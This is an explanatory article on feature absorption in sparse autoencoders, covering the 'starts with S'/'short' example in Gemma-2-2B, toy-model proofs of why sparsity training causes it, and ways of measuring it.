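# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: why latents cannot be read literally

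## What feature absorption is: a "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into units that a person can read. A unit that appears to track a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", fails to activate on some words that fit the concept. A unit for something narrower, such as the word "short", carries the missing information instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named and measured the effect in *A is for Absorption*, a preprint posted in September 2024, and later revised the paper to attribute absorption to training for sparsity. The paper was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

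### Activations, features and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much evidence suggests that models represent many concepts as directions in this space. For example, the further an activation extends along the "starts with S" direction, the more strongly the model represents that the word starts with S. A concept represented this way is called a feature.

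For years, individual neurons seemed hard to interpret, though they are the obvious place to look for a model's features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that one potential cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time. If this is right, researchers can't find the features by examining neurons one by one, and need another way to recover these combinations.

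Recent work disputes the premise that neurons are tangled. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the classic examples of tangled neurons had been misread, including one he had helped to publish. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. These results bear on whether interpreters need sparse autoencoders, but they don't make sparse autoencoders more reliable for the many people who already use them.

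### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation, converts it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. The entries of the longer list are the latents. If x is the activation, z the list of latents and x̂ the reconstruction, then in the basic design that Bricken and colleagues used:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

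x̂ = Dz + c

The upper equation is the encoder. Each latent has its own row of weights in the matrix E, and the match between that row and the activation determines how strongly the latent fires. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a poor match leaves the latent off. The lower equation is the decoder. Each latent's column in the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and an active latent adds that direction to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The offsets b and c are also learned. A latent's encoder row need not match its decoder column, so the latent may not fire on exactly the inputs that contain the content it adds.

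Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activity, which encourages the SAE to use few latents at a time, and λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. No term in the formula refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of an activation will also list its features, but when absorption occurs, it doesn't.

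An SAE's width is its total number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

Latents have no names after training. To label one, a researcher usually looks at a dashboard of the text on which it fires most strongly (the website Neuronpedia hosts them for popular SAEs) and writes down what the examples have in common. If they all start with S, the label is "starts with S". Whether that label is right depends on the latent's precision and recall. Precision is the share of tokens activating the latent that start with S, and recall is the share of tokens starting with S that activate it. A dashboard gives decent evidence about precision but none about recall, because it only lists tokens that activate the latent.

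When people did check recall, it was often poor. In July 2024, two months before the absorption preprint, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a test of latents that the company had showcased earlier that year. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to each of several concepts. In most of the snippets rated most relevant to a concept, the matching latent did not fire at all. For example, the latent for brain science did not fire anywhere in a passage on why axons fail to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system. Other latents fired on some of the missed text, and the researchers suggested that a family of latents might cover a concept jointly, but this did not fully explain the gaps.

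Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale. Their latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Such observations don't show whether the substitute latent represents the general concept as well as its own, a question Chanin and colleagues answered for the word "short".

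### The case of "short"

Chanin and colleagues chose a task on which recall is easy to measure, naming the first letter of a word. Anyone can list every token in a model's vocabulary that starts with S, so it is clear which tokens a "starts with S" latent should activate on. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs from a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released in *Gemma Scope* (2024). These SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant of the encoder above in which a latent stays at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. To get the model to name a letter, Chanin and colleagues gave it a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word with the answer left blank.

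They also trained linear probes to measure independently where the model represents the first letter. Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn from labelled activations to detect one concept. A probe for S computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and classifies the word as starting with S if the total is high enough. Its weights form a direction that estimates the model's own "starts with S" feature. The probe detects S-words far more reliably than the best SAE latent does, so when the latent misses a word, the information may still be in the activation.

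The example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Judging by its dashboard, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. It classifies S-words with an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. But latent 6510 does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, and its dashboard shows almost only variants of the word "short".

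A latent for the word "short" should fire on "short", so its firing alone doesn't show that it also represents "starts with S". To check this, Chanin and colleagues compared its decoder direction with the probe direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.12, only about a fifth of the main latent's but well above chance. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in magnitude. The "short" latent's direction therefore includes a small component of "starts with S".

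Latent 1085 adds little along the probe direction per unit of activation, but it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent. If decoder directions have length one, a latent adds its activation multiplied by its cosine with the probe. A main latent that fires at strength 1 with a cosine of about 0.6 adds about 0.6, and a "short" latent that fires at strength 5 with a cosine of 0.12 adds the same amount. The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains about as much of the probe direction as the reconstruction of any other S-word, even though the "starts with S" latent contributes nothing.

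The evidence so far concerns what the SAE writes into its reconstruction. To find out what the model uses, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents, setting each to zero and measuring how the model's output changed. They measured the model's score (its logit) for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself disturb the model. For "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent had an effect below 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 cuts the odds of the correct letter, relative to a letter with the average score, by a factor of about 400. At this layer, the model's answer "S" depends on the latent for "short".

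Latent 1085 might still matter because it identifies the word, with later layers looking up the spelling of "short" from the word's identity and not using a general "starts with S" direction. In that case, the main latent would be inactive simply because there was no S signal to detect. Chanin and colleagues tested this by projecting the probe direction out of latent 1085, which means subtracting the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe. The ablation effect disappeared. Because the cosine between the two directions is 0.12, the subtraction leaves over 99% of the length of the latent's direction. Almost everything that distinguishes "short" from other words was therefore still there, but it no longer helped the model name the letter. This rules out the word-identity explanation for what latent 1085 contributes. The model does use the general direction on "short", but the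 SAE represents it with latent 1085 instead of the main latent.

In their terms, latent 1085 has absorbed the "starts with S" feature. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the word "short" always starts with S. Latent 6510 is the main latent and latent 1085 is the absorbing latent. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption across hundreds of other SAEs.

### Splitting without lost cases

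Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which is mostly harmless. In splitting, a wider SAE has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. For example, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for "starts with L", 7112 and 7657, one for upper case and the other for lower case. Together they cover every word that starts with L, so watching both is enough to detect them all.

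This division also shows up in classifier performance. In a layer 0 SAE, adding a second latent to a one-latent classifier for L raised its F1 by around 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. Two latents therefore provided nearly all of the SAE's ability to detect L, and both have short, accurate descriptions.

An accurate label for latent 6510 would read "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other words whose first letter another latent encodes". Absorption may therefore be partly a labelling problem, and a better label would help. But the exceptions follow no rule that a reader could guess from the examples, and the extent of absorption for a given letter varies widely between SAEs trained on the same model. The label "short" for latent 1085 would also need correcting, because it omits the one component of that latent that the model uses to name the letter.

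### What the gaps do to a latent in use

Absorption interferes with three of the uses that Bricken and colleagues listed for a good set of latents: monitoring a model for a particular feature, changing the model's behaviour and working out how it produced an output.

Absorption is a problem for monitoring because the missed cases cluster. A detector that misses one S-word in five at random will still catch a word that comes up repeatedly. A detector with an absorbed case can miss the same word every time, even if it works well on other words. Anyone can find such gaps for first letters by checking the vocabulary, but a concept such as deception has no list of true cases to check, so it is harder to tell what an inactive latent means.

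Editing a latent means changing its value to change what the model does. Chanin and colleagues tried this on first letters. They zeroed the latent that best matched the probe for a word's true first letter, then set the latent for a randomly chosen new letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. If the two latents fully controlled the letter, the model should have named the new one. They ran the experiment on Gemma Scope SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, across layers 0 to 9. The narrower SAEs gave better results, and the most successful edits came at an L0 between 75 and 150. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the new letter replaced the old one to a substantial degree on average, but some tokens switched completely while others did not change at all.

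Absorption would produce failures of this kind. On "short", latent 6510 is already at zero, so setting it to zero would change nothing, and latent 1085 would still supply the S. Absorption is a plausible cause, but Chanin and colleagues did not trace the unaffected tokens to it, and there are other possible causes. For example, some of the letter information may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or the average value may be too weak to override the original letter on some words.

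The third use is circuit analysis, in which researchers trace a behaviour through a small network of latents that affect one another. A circuit for naming the first letter of S-words should contain a "starts with S" latent as one node. With absorption, it needs latent 6510 plus a separate node for every word whose latent has taken over the S, and Chanin and colleagues warn that the circuit may need far more latents than expected. Researchers can also infer the wrong mechanism from the labels. Someone who traced the circuit for "short" alone would find latent 1085 but not latent 6510, and could reasonably conclude that the model has a special route for spelling that word. The projection test suggests that the model instead uses an ordinary "starts with S" direction, which the SAE has stored in the latent for "short".

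## Why training for sparsity produces absorption

An SAE's training loss penalizes latent activity, so the loss is lower when the latent for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. Separate latents for the letter and the word would both have to fire on "short", whereas with absorption the word's latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction. Seven months before the absorption preprint, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that this penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of single features. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this claim for one parent feature and one child feature.

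### The calculation for a parent and a child

Let f₁ be the direction of the parent ("starts with S") and f₂ the direction of the child ("short"). The proof assumes that both directions have length one, that they are perpendicular, and that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. The child never occurs without the parent. An activation therefore contains both features (with probability p₁₁), the parent alone (p₁₀) or neither. The SAE has no offsets, and its two latents have these weights:

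| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The number δ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of absorption. At δ = 0, each latent detects one feature and adds that feature to the reconstruction. At δ = 1, the child's latent also adds the whole parent feature, and the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present.

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, or zero if that is negative. When the parent occurs alone, the main latent fires at 1 and the child's latent stays off, so the reconstruction is f₁, as it should be. When both features occur, the main latent fires at (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child's latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is then

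(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and minimizing reconstruction error does not push training toward the clean solution.

The sparsity penalty does distinguish between them. The two activations add up to 2 − δ when both features occur and to 1 when the parent occurs alone, so the average is

sparsity cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

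The sparsity term falls steadily as δ rises. Within this family of weights, full absorption therefore gives the lowest loss for any penalty above zero, provided the child ever occurs. For example, suppose the parent is present in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The sparsity term is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

An SAE could reduce its sparsity penalty without changing its reconstructions by making its decoder columns longer and its activations smaller, which is why Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every column at one. The proof doesn't fix the lengths, and the column f₂ + δf₁ is longer than one, so the reduction in the penalty might come from the extra length. A short calculation that is not in the paper shows that most of the reduction remains when the column has length one. The child's latent then has to fire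 at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the penalty when both features occur is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to √2, or about 1.41, at δ = 1. In the example, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25.

### What trained toy models do

The proof shows that absorption lowers the training loss, but an SAE might not learn it in practice. To test this, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time, always at strength 1. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each.

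The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), though still 5% of the time overall. The SAE learned the δ = 1 solution: the parent's latent fired when the parent occurred alone and was silent when the child was present, and the child's latent had a decoder column that mixed the two features. In one run, the child's latent fired at 1.42 when both features were present, which fits the calculated √2 for decoder columns of length one. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed clean. Since the SAE had enough latents for every feature and no two feature directions overlapped, the hierarchy is the only plausible cause.

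Absorption leaves a mismatch between encoder and decoder. The main latent's encoder row contains a negative amount of the child, which creates the gap in its firing, but its decoder column is still the pure parent direction. The absorbing latent has a pure child direction in its encoder row and a mixture in its decoder column. Absorption is therefore easy to miss. The main latent's decoder direction looks correct, and the absorbing latent's dashboard shows only the child, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. At δ = 1, the encoder and decoder directions of each latent have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, compared with 1 for a clean latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch to detect absorption, though they note that it can have other causes. The mismatch also motivates one proposed remedy, forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights.

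### Partial absorption

Features in a language model probably vary in strength from one context to another. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, the main latent no longer went fully silent on every joint input:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
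| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The absorbing latent's fixed decoder column can explain the numbers. It makes the latent add the parent and the child in a fixed ratio, and here the latent supplies the parent at a strength of about 0.78 whenever the child is present. The main latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the absorbing latent supplies slightly too much, and the main latent stays off because it can't fire negatively to correct this.

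A weak activation is therefore poor evidence that the parent is weak. The main latent's activation of 0.22 occurs with the parent at full strength, and a reader who dismisses low activations as noise would miss it.

By the same reasoning, absorption becomes less attractive as the strengths vary more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) analyses the case in which the child can be stronger than the parent. Full absorption then can't reconstruct every input exactly, because it would sometimes require a negative activation from the main latent. But unequal strengths are no obstacle if their ratio is constant. If the child is always five times as strong as the parent, and decoder columns have length one, full absorption cuts the sparsity penalty on a joint input from 6 to about 5.1. That is a larger reduction than the 0.59 when the two are equally strong.

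### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Many real hierarchies have exceptions. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent and the child then occurs by itself, the latent adds a parent that isn't there. In the family of weights above, this produces a squared error of δ². With p₀₁ as the probability that the child occurs alone, the terms of the loss that depend on δ are

−λp₁₁δ + p₀₁δ²

This extension is not in the paper either, but it follows from the same weights. The loss is lowest at δ = λp₁₁/(2p₀₁), or at δ = 1 if the formula gives a value above 1. So absorption increases with the sparsity penalty and with how often the two features occur together, and decreases with how often the child occurs alone. If the child never occurs alone, even a tiny penalty produces full absorption. In the toy model with independent features, the child occurs alone three times as often as it occurs with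 the parent, and λ was 0.00003. The best δ is then about 0.000005, which explains the clean recovery.

Chanin and colleagues tested a case in between, in which the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. On joint inputs, the main latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. With a penalty four times as strong, it stopped firing on these inputs. The child's latent then fired at 1.40 when both features were present and at 0.70 when the child was alone, where it reconstructed only about half of the child and an equal amount of the absent parent. The formula predicts the direction of this change but not its size, because training can also change weights that the formula holds fixed.

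### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Many newer SAEs do not penalize the sum of activations. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so an average of k latents are active per input. Chanin and colleagues trained one with k = 2 on 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child was present in 60% of those cases, and each of the other ten features was present 15% of the time. The SAE showed the same absorption pattern. Training favors absorption here because the number of active latents is limited, so if one latent can cover both the parent and the child, another can fire to reconstruct something else.

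But the budget of two latents per input in this experiment was slightly too small to represent every feature separately. At those rates, an average of 2.14 features are present per input. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the budget. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that BatchTopK SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high, and concluded that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The toy experiment therefore shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but not whether a BatchTopK SAE with a sufficient budget would also absorb.

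### How far the result extends

The proof compares SAEs that differ only in δ. It shows that full absorption beats clean separation, but not that it beats every other arrangement, and it assumes perpendicular features of constant, equal strength. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how the data arose. It considers an idealized SAE with optimal activations for each input, an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one, and derives a condition that any stable solution must satisfy. For a pair of latents, the condition limits the cosine between their decoder columns according to the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. When a parent latent is off, the child's latent is always zero, so the range shrinks to a single point and the condition holds only if the two columns are identical.

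Separate parent and child latents are therefore never stable in this setting. Absorption removes the instability by turning a latent for "dog" into one for "dog, but not labrador". This latent never fires together with the "labrador" latent, so the pair can be stable.

Dorrell also checked a real SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated the condition on the SAE's training corpus. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and they tended to involve one latent that fired only when another did. This suggests that the check can detect hierarchies among latents, and that training had removed them on the training corpus. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a stable solution, and the derivation ignores the limits of particular encoders.

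Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that hierarchical concepts lead to absorbed solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. Training could get stuck in such a solution even when a better one exists.

These results all concern a gap in the parent's latent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a single parent direction replaces the latents for its children.

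### Is there a correct set of features?

If we say that the "starts with S" latent should have fired on "short", we seem to be assuming that "starts with S" is one of the correct units for describing the model. If there are no correct units, a latent for "starts with S, except 'short'" may be as legitimate as any other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give this objection some support. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed information. To test whether latents are indivisible, they trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE often broke these latents into meaningful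 parts. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, contained components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

Leask and colleagues also explain why sparsity can favour latents for combinations of features, even when the features are independent. An SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A wider SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one has to fire. The wider SAE then has no latent for "blue", and its training loss does not penalise this.

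Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a correct set of features. They prove that if a model's representations are exact sparse combinations of a sufficiently varied set of features, any smaller set that describes them must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also trained SAEs of nine widths on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE.

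One of their examples looks much like absorption. In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for inputs starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the rate fell to 24%, and a separate "ab" latent had a decoder direction that included part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, the rate was back up to 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per input as the largest ones, which suggests the sparsity limit was too tight. This is evidence that at least some gaps are artefacts of training and not legitimate alternative units. But Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

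The best reply to the objection is that latent 6510 isn't interpretable by Chanin and colleagues' standard, whether or not "starts with S" is a fundamental unit. They call a latent interpretable if it behaves the way it appears to on a reasonable inspection. Someone reading latent 6510's dashboard would expect it to fire on "short", but it doesn't. The ablations on "short" show that the model itself uses the general direction on that word, so the expectation is not just a human preference.

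The blue-square case is different, because a reader who sees a latent for blue squares can label it correctly. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of a latent for deceptive behaviour that doesn't fire on deception on Mondays, a gap that no reader would guess.

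## How to test a latent for absorbed cases

### Why the usual checks miss absorption

The examples that activate a latent most strongly can't show which cases it misses, and automated checks that rely on such examples have much the same limitation. In the most common check, automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

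*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent to check predictions of whether the latent fires. Ten are random, two are among the latent's strongest examples, and two are activating passages sampled in proportion to their strength. The latent fires in the last four by construction, so a miss can only appear in the random passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the latent misses a fifth of those. Ten random passages will then include a missed case about once in 500 tests. Misses of common concepts can go undetected because the predictions are about whole passages. If a "starts with S" latent misses "short" but fires on another S-word nearby, the prediction still counts as correct.

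In SAEBench, automated interpretability scores generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse over the same range for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once. Choosing the SAE with the best interpretability score could therefore easily lead to more absorption.

The score is repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the test five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and the results varied by only about 0.5%. But it could not check the score against known features, because the synthetic data used for such checks contains no natural language to describe.

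### A causal test for labelled concepts

If a researcher has a list of true cases, finding the misses is straightforward. The harder part is showing that another latent has taken over the concept. Chanin and colleagues do both for first letters, with a procedure that would work for any labelled concept the model can be prompted to name in one token:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on 80% of the labelled tokens, and keep the other 20% for finding missed cases.
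2. Find the main latents by k-sparse probing. Train a classifier on the single most predictive latent, then on the best two, and so on. Keep each added latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03, and stop at the first that doesn't.
3. Collect the held-out tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent on the model's answer. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

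The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe is right on 100 S-words, the main latents miss 8 of them, and 5 of the 8 pass the causal test. The absorption rate is then 5%. The cause of the other three misses is unknown. Several latents might share the missing direction, or it might be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For someone interpreting one latent, the list of eight missed words is more useful than the rate.

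Step 2 keeps harmless feature splitting out of the count. Without it, a latent for lower-case words that start with L would appear to miss every capitalized one.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that values from 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 increase and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect would work about equally well. The cosine threshold is only a quick filter, because roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation. A large ablation effect could also reflect the word's identity, so if a single case matters a lot, it is worth repeating the projection test that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short".

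The test is deliberately conservative. It counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all, so it misses partial absorption. It also misses cases in which two or more latents absorb the feature together. A measured rate of 5% therefore means that at least about 5% of cases are absorbed.

### A score that works at every layer

The causal test also fails in a model's later layers. To answer a question about a word, the model first gathers information at the word's position and then copies it to the position where it will write the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, information about the first letter has been copied by about layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured absorption only up to layer 17, though they expect it to continue in later layers.

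Karvonen and colleagues replace the ablation with a calculation. Let M be the total that the main latents add along the probe direction (activation times cosine), and A the total from all other latents that add a positive amount. If the probe classifies the token correctly, and M is less than the activation's own extent along the probe direction, then

absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the token scores 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

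For example, suppose an activation extends 8 units along the "starts with S" direction, with the main latent supplying 2 of them and an absorbing latent supplying 6. The score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The causal test would not count this token, because the main latent is still active. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs, most absorption was partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both.

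The score doesn't show whether the model uses what the absorbing latents supply. Noise can also inflate it. The formula has optional limits on how many latents can count as absorbing, how closely each must match the probe and how much each must contribute, but all three are off by default in SAEBench. Suppose the main latent supplies 6 units out of 8, and 40 unrelated latents each add 0.05 by chance. A is then 2 and the score is 0.25, although no latent has absorbed anything. Chance contributions in the opposite direction don't cancel these out, because the formula omits them. A moderate score is stronger evidence of absorption if one or two latents account for most of A.

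### Why absorption scores often can't be compared

Other papers have changed the settings again. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts "full absorption" only if a single latent explains at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe. The three definitions differ on almost every point:

| | Main latents | Absorbing latents | Result for one token |
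|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | All silent | One, with a dominant ablation effect and a cosine above 0.025 | Absorbed or not |
| Karvonen and colleagues | May be active, but supply less than the full projection | Any number, with no minimum cosine | A fraction from 0 to 1 |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* | All below 0.00000001 | The largest explains at least 40% of the projection, with a cosine of at least 0.025 | Absorbed or not |

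The token that scored 0.75 above would count as zero under the other two definitions. An SAE with widespread partial absorption could therefore look bad on one measure and nearly perfect on another. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports two different numbers from a single test, an average absorption fraction and a rate of full absorption. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus the absorption score, so higher is better.

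Papers sometimes measure different phenomena. *HiPACE* distinguishes whether an SAE has any latent aligned with the parent concept from whether a latent skips some of the concept's members. A design could improve one without improving the other. A comparison between SAEs is informative only if both scores were produced with the same code, settings, model and layer.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, so it isn't specific to one model or one way of enforcing sparsity. Most were Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used an L1 penalty for both models and also trained TopK SAEs for Llama.

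Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, and Karvonen and colleagues later found the same broad pattern with their projection score. There was no clear trend by layer. The results also varied widely by letter, so a good average is weak evidence about the latent for a particular letter.

The linear probe detected first letters better than the best latent in any SAE, but absorption only partly explains the difference. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. In those with a high L0, they tended to have high recall and low precision, firing on many words that began with other letters. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available. Choosing a less sparse SAE may therefore make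 a latent miss fewer words but produce more false positives.

### Objections to the letter test

Spelling tests offer ideal conditions for absorption. A token's first letter never changes, so every word implies its first letter, and each letter has hundreds of words whose latents could absorb it. Concepts with exceptions should be less prone to absorption. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labels cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

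This is a good reason not to assume that a concept such as deception has the same absorption rate as the letter S. It gives less reason to doubt that absorption affects other concepts, because absorption is caused by hierarchy, not spelling. Other strict hierarchies are easy to find: every pig is a mammal, and everything in India is in Asia. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of concepts like these.

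Another objection is that the direction a probe finds to separate S-words from other words may not be exactly the one the model uses. If the probe picked up something correlated with the letter, unrelated latents could seem to carry the parent feature. This is a bigger problem for the projection score, which depends entirely on the probe direction, than for the causal test, which also requires an effect on the model's own answer. Testing the probe on held-out tokens helps, but a random split could put "short" in the training set and "SHORT" in the test set, so splitting by word would be safer.

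The test also requires a model that represents the concept well enough for a probe to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, and suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling less robustly. A low absorption score in a weak model may therefore be poor evidence about the SAE.

Chanin's 2026 audit covers six SAEBench metrics but omits absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring general quality. The audit therefore doesn't establish how reliable the absorption score is. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each, the SAE that scored best on several metrics was different for each seed. Absorption scores may vary in the same way, so a small difference between two SAEs means little unless it holds up over several training runs.

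### Concepts without labels

Most latents that people care about have no list of true cases, so the simplest approach is to write some. To test a latent labelled "mammal", one could write several sentences about each of various mammals, such as dogs, pigs, whales and bats, and see where the latent fails to activate. Varying the animal matters more than varying the wording, because absorption can stop a latent from activating on an entire subtype. Common subtypes are a good place to start, because an SAE is more likely to have separate latents for them, and absorbing the parent feature into a frequently active latent reduces the sparsity penalty more.

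If the "mammal" latent does not fire on any sentence about pigs, the next step is to see which other latents do and compare their decoder directions with its own. In the toy models, the main latent's decoder kept the correct parent direction despite the gaps in its firing, so that direction can be used in place of a probe. If a "pig" latent has a clear component in that direction, absorption is a likely explanation, and ablating the "pig" latent on a question that depends on pigs being mammals would test this further. With a few hundred sentences, one can train a probe and run the labelled test.

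A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder can suggest which latents to check first, but it is only a weak hint. Handwritten examples can't rule out gaps that the writer didn't think of.

Language models can write the examples at scale. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt included no description of the latent, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

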